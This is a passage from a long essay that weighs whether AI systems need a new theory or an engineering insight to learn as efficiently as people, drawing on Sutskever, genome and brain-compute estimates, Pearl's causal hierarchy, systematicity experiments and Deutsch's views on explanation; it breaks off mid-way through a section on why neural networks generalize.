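Sutskever seems to mean something closer to an insight than a theory. He explained that people in the field no longer discuss every idea freely, which suggests that he could have described this one. He also said that his company, Safe Superintelligence, has enough compute to convince itself and everyone else that its approach is correct, so he expects experiments to settle the question.

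But there is no sharp boundary between the two explanations, because the concepts "already in use" change over time. Carnot had no scale of absolute temperature, but a few decades later any engineer could use one. An idea that takes a new theory to state today might be a one-line instruction in ten years. One person might also find a method by trial and error that another derives.

Researchers may also need some theory to interpret a failed experiment. Sutskever acknowledged that human neurons may do more computing than people think, which could make the principle harder to put into practice. Someone might then find the right method, test it with too little compute and reject it. A theory that predicted how much compute the method needed could prevent that mistake, even if its prediction was as rough as Frisch and Peierls's estimate.

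## The argument that people have a better learning method

People show that faster learning is possible. Something in the brain produces it, so researchers ought to be able to work out what it is and build it into a machine. Sutskever made this argument to Patel in outline, and other writers have supplied steps that Sutskever left out. In full, it runs:

1. People learn better than current models.
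2. Their advantage is not mainly inherited knowledge.
3. It is not mainly extra compute or data.
4. So it lies in the method of learning.
5. The method is compact enough for researchers to find.

### 1. People learn better than models

In tests, small language models learn less grammar than children do from a similar number of words. For most other skills, the evidence that people learn better is everyday observation. Sutskever asked Patel to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but more extreme.

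Patel then asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that some people have "it", and recalled a fellow undergraduate who did. His answer doesn't explain what causes the advantage. The second student may have grown up doing logic puzzles and mathematics, in which case they had practised for more than 100 hours.

Patel suggested that pretraining might correspond to a person's childhood or to three billion years of evolution. Sutskever saw some resemblance to both. But he said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, yet understands it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

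That was in November 2025. GPT-6 Astra has since shown on the ARC-AGI-3 games that a fully pretrained model can sometimes learn from its prompt as fast as people do. The human advantage is much clearer at the earlier stage, when a network with random weights has to become a capable learner.

### 2. The advantage is not mainly inherited knowledge

Evolution could explain such a head start without any difference in learning method. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. Animals are born with highly structured brains, which let them learn very quickly.

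Sutskever replied by distinguishing old skills from recent ones. Evolution has had a long time to prepare people for seeing and moving, so driving, a common example of fast human learning, is weak evidence that people have a better learning method. He recalled that at age five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, despite having spent most of his life in his parents' house, and granted that evolution may explain this. But evolution can't have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, Sutskever said, they "might have just better machine learning, period".

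One weakness of this argument is that people invented mathematics and programming, and presumably shaped them to suit human minds. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) describes children as born with a sense of quantity, from which they gradually learn to count and do arithmetic. Programming draws on language and planning, which are much older than computers. So Sutskever's argument rules out inherited knowledge of calculus, but not inherited traits that make calculus easier to learn. Nor has anyone counted how many exercises a person and a model need to reach the same level in mathematics, as researchers have counted the words each needs to learn grammar.

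Still, an inherited ability that helps with skills invented after it evolved must be very general. The more general it is, the more it resembles the better learning method that Sutskever has in mind.

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs the science organisation Convergent Research, doubts that people are better learners in general. They may only be better at learning "the things that are relevant in the human world", Marblestone told Transformer. Built-in intuitions about faces and social decisions help people deal with each other, but they would not help an AI system predict how a protein will fold. Even ARC-AGI-3 can't settle whether people are better learners in general, because its games rely on basic ideas that people already share. If Marblestone is right, copying the human method might produce a machine that learns social skills quickly but is no better at chemistry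 than today's models.

#### Do children inherit a bias towards human languages?

Language is the hardest case for Sutskever's argument, since it is old enough for evolution to have affected how people learn it. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) defend the linguist Noam Chomsky's hypothesis that children inherit a universal grammar. This is an inductive bias that speeds up learning by limiting the languages a child will consider.

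Bowers and Mitchell draw their evidence from "impossible" languages, which researchers construct to break the rules that all human languages seem to follow, for example by reversing part of each sentence. A learner with a universal grammar should find such languages hard. Bowers and Mitchell reviewed the studies and found that language models often learn them about as easily as real languages, while needing many orders of magnitude more text than a child. Models did struggle when researchers shuffled the words at random, but that left no word order to learn. They also struggled when each sentence length had its own fixed shuffle, which amounts to learning many languages at once.

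Futrell and Mahowald, who helped to write the best-known of these studies, reply that every impossible version was harder for its models to learn than English. Bowers and Mitchell accept that some versions were slightly harder, so the two sides partly disagree about how large a difference matters. Futrell and Mahowald also question whether people behave as the hypothesis predicts. In a 2003 experiment, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Futrell and Mahowald accept that children's biases may be innate, but think work with language models has shown that such biases can be soft preferences useful for much besides language.

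According to *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026), a test of the two views would need a general-purpose learner that has no built-in bias towards language but still comes to prefer the rules people prefer. Such a model would show that a universal grammar isn't necessary, but not that children learn language without one, especially if the model needed a thousand times as much text.

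If a universal grammar explained how quickly children learn language, giving one to a model should help. Bowers and Mitchell cite an attempt that did not make models much more data-efficient, and none of the three biases that Yang and colleagues tried brought consistent gains, but researchers may have built in the wrong biases. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) treats models' need for so much data as evidence in itself that they lack human-like inductive biases, and points out that suitable training can give a network new ones. But a learner's method is part of its inductive bias, so this doesn't show whether people's biases come from knowledge of language or from a better way of learning.

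Inherited knowledge therefore remains a serious explanation for language and a likely one for vision and movement. It is less convincing for mathematics and programming, where the argument that people have a better learning method is strongest, although the measurements in these areas are the poorest.

### 3. The advantage is not mainly extra compute or data

#### Compute

A person might learn from fewer examples by doing more computing on each. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how much computing a brain does from the signals between neurons. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.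 Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software.

A billion seconds is about 32 years, so the computing that a person has done by that age comes to:

10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 500 times as many as a human lifetime. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations (100 human lifetimes' worth), including reinforcement learning.

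On these figures, people get by with much less compute as well as much less data. But the result depends almost entirely on the estimate for the brain:

| Brain's operations per second | Total over 10⁹ seconds | Compared with training Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times less |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times less |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times less |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times more |

The bottom row shows how much computing the brain might do if neurons compute more than people think, a possibility Sutskever raised. Researchers have trained a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron in detail, and Carlsmith notes that a whole brain of such networks could need around 10²¹ operations a second. Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than that, and found the reasons for low estimates more convincing than those for high ones. Imitating a neuron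 can also take far more computing than the neuron's task requires.

At the other extreme, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that one gaming graphics card would be enough both to train a human-level AI from scratch and to run it at human speed. He bases the guess on his views about what the brain computes, but does not defend it there.

Even if Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second is right, compute could still explain part of the gap, because people meet so few words that their brains can do more computing for each one. By age 13, a child's brain has done about 4 × 10²³ operations and the child has met 100 million to 1 billion words, which gives between 4 × 10¹⁴ and 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per word. A model that uses 10²⁶ operations on 10¹³ words does 10¹³ per word, so the child has done 40 to 400 times as much computing for each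 word.

Children use much of their computing for seeing and moving, so the difference in computing for language must be smaller. Compute can't easily replace data with current methods. Entrants to the BabyLM challenge have no limit on compute, and their models still fall well short of children. The brain may need its extra computing per word, but a developer who gave a standard model the same amount would also have to find a way to make it useful.

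#### Data from the senses

Words are only part of a child's data. LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. The estimate is easy to redo. Each optic nerve has roughly a million fibres. Suppose that each fibre carries one byte a second and that the child is awake for 11 hours a day, or 16,000 hours in four years:

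2 million fibres × 1 byte a second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Measured in bytes, the child may have had more data than the model. At six bytes a word, the model's 10¹³ words come to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, half the child's total. If the fibres carried ten bytes a second, the child would have had 20 times as much data as the model.

But there is usually much less to learn from a byte of visual input than from a byte of text. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives over 100 million bytes and learns almost nothing new. Sutskever made a similar point about his own childhood, saying that a five-year-old sees little variety. Text has more to learn from per byte because people have already picked out what seemed worth writing down.

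Sight is clearly not what allows children to learn language from so few words, because children who are blind from birth also grow up to speak fluently, though their first words often come somewhat late. Each ear has about 30,000 nerve fibres, so at the same rate per fibre both ears deliver around 3.5 × 10¹² bytes in four years, which is a thirtieth of what the eyes would have supplied and less than a tenth of the model's text.

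Blind children still touch things, move about and talk to people who answer them, so their learning doesn't show that a child could manage on recordings alone. It also leaves open whether a model would learn faster if it could act on the world and see what happened. Experience of the world has not been enough to make Waymo's driving system learn quickly, however. According to Transformer, the system has covered hundreds of human lifetimes of driving.

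### 4. So the advantage lies in the method

This step works by elimination, so it depends on a complete list of alternatives. It also assumes that one cause accounts for most of the gap. Suppose people need 10,000 times less language than a model. If inherited biases cut the need by a factor of 20, extra computing per word by another 20, and richer experience by another 25, the three together would explain the whole gap (20 × 20 × 25 = 10,000) without a better learning method, and none of them would be the main cause. These numbers are invented, but nobody has measured the real ones well enough to rule this out.

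If people have a better learning method, they might also have learned part of it. Frank's results suggest that children get faster at learning words in part because they already know other words. A model's ability to learn from its prompt likewise develops during pretraining. In both cases, the learner improves how it learns, and the original method only has to start the process.

Some of the method may be inherited. Sutskever described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man stayed articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. To Sutskever, this suggests that evolution has built emotions into the brain's value function, its running estimate of how things are going. That function would be inherited, like knowledge of spiders, but it would speed up the learning of any skill. Engineers could also use it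 as a method.

So the fourth step is safest as the weak claim that the way people learn probably includes something current models lack, even if it explains only part of the gap.

### 5. The method is compact enough to find

#### How much fits in the genome

Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

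The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Recording which of 100 billion neurons a synapse leads to takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even at one bit per synapse, the genome could cover only 0.006% of them.

The genome of the tiny worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify every connection among its 302 neurons. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate that a complete map of these connections takes at most about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome holds 200 million. The human genome is too small to specify every connection in a human brain, so it has to encode rules for growing the brain, and the rest depends on experience.

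Byrnes bases the last step of the argument on this fact. The rules for the brain must be simple enough to fit in a small genome, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes thinks this is mostly due to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The cortex repeats roughly the same six-layered unit about 100 million times. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models don't have.

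The physicist Michael Nielsen reached a more cautious version of this view in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. If half of the difference concerns the brain, that is 125 million bits, equivalent to about 25 million words of English or 30 King James Bibles. Nielsen thought that a group of specialists might master that much, though no one person could. He admitted that the key to intelligence could instead be something we share with chimpanzees, in which case we would learn little from the difference.

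Nielsen also describes an experiment from 2000 in which Mriganka Sur's team rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed a map of visual directions that was clearly similar to the usual one but less orderly, and the ferrets could respond to flashes of light. This suggests that different parts of the brain learn by common principles. But the tests measured only crude vision, so nobody knows how well the ferrets could see.

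The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky took the opposite view, that intelligence comes from hundreds of different mechanisms: "The trick is that there is no trick." He pointed to the brain's many specialised regions. Nielsen replied that different regions may still follow the same principles, just as planets and comets move differently under the same force of gravity.

#### A short genome can carry a strong bias

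The genome arithmetic rules out inheriting a large store of knowledge, but even a short bias can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. For example, a machine with 20 switches and a lamp has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible switch settings. A learner with no bias has to try all of them, because the settings it has tried give it no basis for predicting the others. If the learner is told in one sentence that exactly one switch controls the lamp and that the lamp is lit when that switch is on, it can find the switch in at most five trials by turning on only half of the remaining candidates each time.

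Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich tried something similar with language. They wrote a program that generates small random networks of rules, each with a few dozen parts, and had each network produce a sequence of bytes. They then trained a model with 300 million weights on 150 billion bytes of these sequences and no human language. Since each sequence followed new rules, the model could predict each one only by working out its rules as it went along.

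The model then processed Wikipedia text in six languages with its weights fixed. At first it assigned equal probability to all 256 possible bytes, which is a loss of 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes, its loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. At 2.4 bits, the model gives the correct next byte a probability of about 19% on average, compared with 0.4% at the start. A million bytes is about 170,000 English words, which a child hears in roughly one to eight days.

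Predicting bytes falls far short of understanding a language, and the model needed a great deal of artificial data to learn the bias. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich also chose the program's settings by checking which ones gave the best results on real languages, so the bias was partly tuned to language. But the program is short enough that a genome could easily hold a description of that size, and the bias is broad enough that the same model also compressed music, DNA and computer code better than standard compression software.

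Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a short genome can pass on a finished skill. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and a much smaller one, the "genome", to generate the first network's weights. A network generated by a genome 322 times smaller than itself got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with about 98% after full training. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) likewise found that networks generated from a strict bottleneck could perform as well as networks trained directly.

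The digit network's inherited weights gave it a head start but did not make it learn faster. When Shuvaev and colleagues switched it to pictures of clothes, it learned slightly more slowly than a network that started from random weights. In a second experiment, on colour photographs, the inherited weights again gave a better start without speeding up later learning. These results support Sutskever's distinction between inheriting knowledge and having a better method. But the researchers had selected their genomes for performance at birth. Evolution could also have selected for quick learning, and Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich came closer to testing that kind of selection.

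Marblestone suggests that evolution put such a bias in the brain's loss and reward functions, which determine what each part of the brain tries to learn and when. In *Adam Marblestone*, another interview with Patel, he said that machine learning has neglected these functions. He draws on Byrnes's work, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises as a division of the brain into two systems: a learning subsystem that starts out random and learns from experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that sets the learning subsystem's goals and rewards.

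Marblestone gave the example of a spider. The steering subsystem can make a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. Part of the learning subsystem then learns to predict the flinch. Because that part has access to everything the person knows, it soon also reacts to the sentence "There's a spider on your back". The genome only has to describe the scuttling, and learning extends the fear to words and pictures.

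Patel observed that this would solve the puzzle of the small genome. A reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them would take up very little space. He put the genome at 3 gigabytes, which allows a whole byte for each base pair. Two bits are enough, which reduces the total to 750 megabytes and strengthens his point.

#### How compact is compact?

A learning method could be complicated and still fit in the genome. At 50 characters a line, the genome's 750 megabytes would hold 15 million lines of code. Most of that describes the rest of the body, but even 1% would be 150,000 lines. The genome is also not a complete set of instructions, because it needs a living cell to read it, much as a compressed file needs software to unpack it.

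Byrnes and Marblestone both expect the brain's design to be short, but their views would lead researchers to look for different things. If Byrnes is right about the cortex, one learning algorithm might provide most of the benefit. If the advantage comes from a thousand reward functions that evolution added one at a time, each would be simple, but there would be no single insight to find. Marblestone sees some support for the second possibility in the steering regions, which contain many more strange and specialised cell types than the cortex does. This suggests that much of the genome's information about the brain describes those cells.

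Nielsen hoped for a simple algorithm but did not expect anyone to write artificial intelligence in a thousand lines of code. He quoted the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who said in the 1980s that some of the developments under discussion might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". On that view, the method is small enough for people to understand, but finding it takes many separate discoveries.

#### A short method may still need a new theory

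The weakest part of the argument is the inference that a learning method can be found by experiment because its description is compact. There are about 10²⁴¹ possible descriptions of 100 characters, at eight bits each. Nobody could test them all, so researchers need either to know roughly where to look or to get better results as they come closer to the right one.

Evolution found the method without any theory, which shows that trial and error can work. But it had hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals, and each small improvement had to help an animal survive. Engineers can try ideas far faster, and they can also copy from the brain, though copying has achieved little so far. Byrnes notes that there are dozens of contradictory theories of what the six layers of the cortex do, and that the simulations built on them are toy models.

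Short ideas can also depend on concepts that nobody has yet. Nielsen uses Newton's law of gravitation as an example of a simple explanation for something that had looked hopelessly complicated. The law fits on one line, but a 16th-century astronomer could not have written it, because it relies on concepts of force and mass that Newton first had to make precise.

Byrnes's own example supports the same conclusion. To show that a simple idea can go unnoticed for a long time, he cites causal inference, the study of how to tell what causes what. He says it confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others provided an elegant framework. Statisticians had long had symbols for "A and B tend to occur together" but no agreed symbols for "A makes B happen". Pearl's framework is compact, and people can now learn it from a textbook, but it consists of new concepts. If the brain's method is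 like that, the field lacks a theoretical foundation, even though the method might fit on a page.

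## The argument that a theory is missing

Researchers who think machine learning lacks a theory usually start from something people can do that current methods seem unable to do, such as working out what causes what, recombining familiar parts or coming up with new explanations. Others start from neural networks, because the standard theory of learning does not explain why they work on new cases at all. Any of these arguments could show that nobody can build a better learner until the theory exists, or only that nobody will understand the learner without it.

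### Causes and correlations

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Judea Pearl argued that machine learning worked almost entirely from statistics and so faced limits that more data could not remove. He sorted questions into three levels: what we see (what does a symptom tell me about a disease?), what we do (will aspirin cure my headache?), and what might have been (did the aspirin cure my headache?). Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one.

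Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether they exercised today and whether they feel well.

| | Feels well | Does not feel well |
|---|---|---|
| Exercised | 40 | 10 |
| Did not exercise | 10 | 40 |

Perhaps exercise (X) affects how people feel (Y). In this model, half of the people exercise for reasons unrelated to how they feel, and 80% of those who exercise feel well afterward, compared with 20% of the rest. Or perhaps Y affects X. In this model, half of the people wake up feeling well, and 80% of them go on to exercise, compared with 20% of the rest. Both models produce exactly this table, since 50 × 0.8 = 40 either way.

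When all 100 people are made to exercise, 80 of them will feel well if X causes Y. Only 50 will if Y causes X, because making people exercise doesn't change how they felt when they woke up. In Pearl's notation, P(Y | X), the chance of feeling well among people who happen to exercise, is 0.8 in both models. P(Y | do(X)), the chance when someone sets X from outside, is 0.8 if X causes Y and 0.5 if Y causes X. Pearl wrote that passive observation is not enough "regardless of how big the data". Even a survey of a billion people would have the same proportions under both models, so it could not tell them apart.

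Observations can sometimes answer such a question if someone adds assumptions about causes. Suppose that good sleep makes people likelier both to exercise and to feel well, and that nothing else affects both. If 60% of people sleep well, and exercise leaves 90% of good sleepers and 50% of bad sleepers feeling well, then making everyone exercise gives:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

Looking only at people who already exercise would make exercise seem more beneficial than it is. If 90% of them are good sleepers, 86% of them feel well. But the assumption that sleep is the only common cause of exercising and feeling well has to come from outside the data, and Pearl points out that in a case like this we can't even use the data to test it.

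Someone with a model of causes can imagine the result of an action without trying it. Pearl also proposed that giving machines this ability would remove the main obstacle to faster learning.

#### Models that read about experiments and run their own

Pearl's limit applies to learners that receive only data like the survey. Language models also read reports of what happened when people intervened, and after ChatGPT appeared, Pearl accepted that this made a difference. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview with Mackenzie (2023), he described asking ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two riflemen on a captain's signal would have lived if one of them had held fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT explained that the other shot would still have been fatal, and Pearl gave the answer an A+. But he thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would have to start again on an inoculation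 problem with the same structure.

Pearl put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths", arguing that a chess program learns the effects of moves it has tried but can't infer the effects of others. That is true of a program that keeps a separate score for every move. A neural network can estimate the value of an untried move from similar ones, though the estimate may be wrong.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested whether a system could learn to experiment just by studying other people's experiments. They trained an agent to imitate an expert that intervened on each of five variables, A to E, worked out which affected which, and then used the results to raise one of them. D never affected E in the training examples but was the main influence on it in the test. The agent ran its experiments,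 found the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Pearl's limit stands, because the agent still had to intervene during the test, but it had learned how to get past that limit from recordings alone.

Language models have been much less impressive at working out causes from numbers. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) gave them 48 puzzles, each with four to seven variables, a small table of observations and a few interventions, and asked them to draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. A standard statistical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, slightly below the 23.6% for drawing arrows at random. Claude did better, at 36.1%, when it could not intervene. Deb and colleagues present these results mainly as a check on the benchmark, and both models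 are now well behind the leading ones. The models also couldn't write and run programs, whereas an agent with a computer could run the algorithm that beat them. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) similarly recommends leaving causal conclusions to formal methods and having agents prepare the data and explain the output.

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, go further and claim to have proved that the failure is fundamental. Under their theorem, a model must give almost the same score to two causal diagrams whose written descriptions are almost identical, provided that its internal features hardly change during training. Large networks usually do change their features, so the proof does not cover them. Roy and Parbhoo also illustrate the theorem with a pair of diagrams, A → B → C and A ← B → C, that no learner could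 tell apart by observation alone.

Another theorem supports part of Pearl's case. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that any agent that adapts well to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, however its developers trained it. So causal knowledge seems necessary for robust generalization, but developers may not have to build it in.

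In a February 2026 social media post quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026), Pearl still held that no amount of scaling will turn language models into AGI, partly because they learn from doctors' interpretations of hospital data rather than from the data itself. Developers could supply the data, though, and Pearl's own theorem implies that a model could learn little about causes from the raw records without experiments or assumptions.

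The limit also applies to people. A child overcomes it by acting, for example by dropping a spoon to see what happens, and developers can let models act too. Building such a model doesn't require a new theory of causation, and Pearl and others have already developed the theory for cases where no one can run the experiment.

### Recombining familiar parts

Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, and in 1988 they argued that neural networks could not explain it. A system that works with symbols stores the thought as something like loves(John, Mary), with separate parts in a definite arrangement, so it can also represent loves(Mary, John) by rearranging the same parts. The design of a neural network does not guarantee that a network able to represent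 one of these thoughts can represent the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn showed in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that a network can't distinguish some thoughts from others if it represents each one only as a set of active features. For "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", such a network switches on *loves* and *hates*, and marks John and Bill as subjects and Mary and Sally as objects. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" switches on exactly the same features. The designer could add a feature for every combination, such as *John-who-loves-Mary*, but would then need roughly as many features as there are sentences.

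Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, as a computer's circuits do, but denied that networks offered a rival explanation of thought. They argued that if every mind that understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", a theory of the mind should explain why. A network that happens to handle both sentences does not explain the connection.

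#### From philosophy to a training method

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues turned the complaint into a list of abilities to build. They wanted machines to learn models of causes, build new concepts from old parts, and use earlier learning to speed up later learning. They also wanted machines to start with a basic grasp of objects and people's goals, as infants do.

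Lake and colleagues' main example was Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's game-playing network had practised for 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester with about two hours' practice. Two of the researchers watched an expert on YouTube for two minutes and matched the professional's score within 20 minutes of play. They could also have switched at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the network would have needed retraining. A reviewer objected that people come to the game with years of relevant experience. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since machines would need similarly rich knowledge to draw on.

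Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, then tried to produce systematicity by changing only the training. They used an invented language in which *dax* means a red circle, *wif* a green one and *lug* a blue one. Other words are instructions:

- *fep* repeats the circle before it three times, so *dax fep* is red red red.
- *blicket* puts one circle between two copies of another, so *wif blicket dax* is green red green.
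- *kiki* swaps what comes before it with what comes after, so *dax kiki lug* is blue red.

Someone who has worked this out can tell that *wif blicket dax kiki lug* means blue green red green. In an online experiment, 25 people saw 14 examples and then got 80.7% of new instructions exactly right.

The network was a standard transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only 1.4 million weights. It trained on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated language, a few examples and some new instructions to interpret. Because a word such as *dax* changed meaning from task to task, memorizing its meaning was useless, and the network had to learn to work out a language from examples. After training, with its weights fixed, it got 82.4% of the new instructions right when it sampled its answers and 100% when it always gave its most probable answer.

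A similar method worked on an established test. In one part of it, a network sees the verb "jump" only on its own during training, and must then carry out commands such as "jump around right twice". The error rate was 99.27% with ordinary training and 0.22% with the new method. But the network still failed on every command that required a longer output than any in training.

#### What later tests found

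In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested Lake and Baroni's most systematic network on 100 new strings from the same language, with every pairing of words and colours. It was always right on 51 strings, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one string, its accuracy ranged from 16% when yellow was the new colour to 62% when green was. The network's training included instructions to repeat something between two and eight times, but it could not learn to repeat something once or nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any instructions of length four, it could not reliably follow instructions of that length.

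They did not test people on these strings, but they doubt that anyone would make the same mistakes. The failures also fit Lake and Baroni's earlier statement that their method works only when a new task resembles the training tasks. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) likewise found that the network failed on several examples.

This network was tiny, and large language models can combine ideas far more freely. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, which Lake helped to write, cites the example of a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. It attributes the improvement to scale and to training that rewards recombination and gives models practice at it, and concludes that the gap with people is "smaller than ever before". Models still make mistakes with unusual combinations and small changes of wording, but people are not perfectly systematic either.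 The variety of training examples seems to matter more than their number. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that image models trained from scratch learned to recombine features when they had seen many different combinations, but that more examples of the same combinations were not enough.

Lake and Baroni's training method is an engineering insight, because they could describe it with existing concepts and measure its success on a benchmark without first explaining why it worked. Philosophy helped them decide what to measure, since the "jump" test descends from Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. But the improvement came without an answer to the original question of why no mind understands a sentence but not a simple rearrangement of it, which is still open. An answer would matter for understanding minds, and perhaps for guaranteeing that a model will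 never fail on such a rearrangement.

### Creating new explanations

The physicist David Deutsch made a more sweeping claim in *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay in the magazine Aeon. Deutsch was sure that artificial general intelligence is possible, because a computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain. But Deutsch argued that nobody could program it without a new philosophical theory of how minds create explanations, and that experiments could not replace the theory because builders would not know what they were trying to build.

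Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise them, and that nobody can derive an explanation from past observations. For most of Deutsch's life, every calendar had shown a year beginning with 19. A system that only extended patterns would have predicted that this would continue, but Deutsch expected the change in 2000 because he knew how calendars work.

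Deutsch ends the essay hopefully, suggesting that a single idea might be all that is missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. This sounds like Sutskever's "machine learning principle", but Deutsch expected the idea to come from philosophy, while Sutskever expects to confirm his with a large computer.

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher who co-founded the company Unreasonable Labs, has the narrower worry that a trained model can't form truly new ideas on its own. He told Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net. Adding data and weights makes the mesh finer, but "it's still a net", and some ideas fall through its small holes. In Cao's view, people keep revising a network of concepts, which is how our ancestors could arrive at ideas such as number and entropy. A trained model's weights are fixed, so he thinks it can only recombine what it has stored.

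#### The test from mathematics

The mathematical proofs of 2026 are a hard test for both views. GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture was not in its training data, because no proof existed. A proof also gives reasons why a statement must be true, which is more than extending a pattern. The model's developers had no philosophical theory of how explanations arise. If Deutsch meant that machines could not create important new knowledge without such a theory, the proofs refute that claim. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence, because a mathematician worked on it with Claude.

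A narrower version of Deutsch's claim could still be true. People had already posed these problems, in some cases more than a century earlier, and mathematicians agreed on what counts as a proof. A scientist often has neither advantage. When Rudolf Clausius introduced entropy, nobody had asked anyone to define it, and no program could check the answer. A clear counterexample would be a model that came up with its own concept and used it to answer questions nobody had thought to ask. The proofs don't show whether models can do that.

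Cao's argument has a gap, because fixed weights need not stop a model from forming a new concept. A computer can likewise run a new program without any change to its processor. The model can write down a definition, name it and reason with it for as long as the text stays in its context. GPT-6 Astra did something like this when it invented a compact notation for the rules of unfamiliar games. Fixed weights do make it hard to keep a concept and build on it for years, but that is a problem of continual learning rather than of originality.

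Unreasonable Labs combines a language model with a system that manipulates explicit concepts, but its own evidence doesn't show that this approach finds ideas a language model alone couldn't. When asked for a printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, the company's platform proposed a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and editor gave the same task to Claude Opus 4.8, and its design looked similar and passable to their untrained eyes. For decades, scientists have also been publishing papers on lattices inspired by butterfly wings.

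Adding explicit concepts to a language model, as Cao proposes, would be an engineering insight rather than a theory if it worked, because researchers have known how to program such concepts since the 1950s. Only Deutsch argues that a theory has to come first, and the best evidence against this is how much machines have discovered without one.

### Why networks generalize

The remaining argument concerns networks that already work. In classical statistics, a flexible model is risky because its many adjustable numbers can fit chance features of the training data, which makes it fail on new cases. A model with few adjustable numbers may be too simple to fit the true pattern, so the best choice lies in between.

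A standard formula makes the danger precise. Suppose a learner picks one of N possible rules after seeing n independent examples. With 95% confidence,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((ln N + 3) ÷ 2n)

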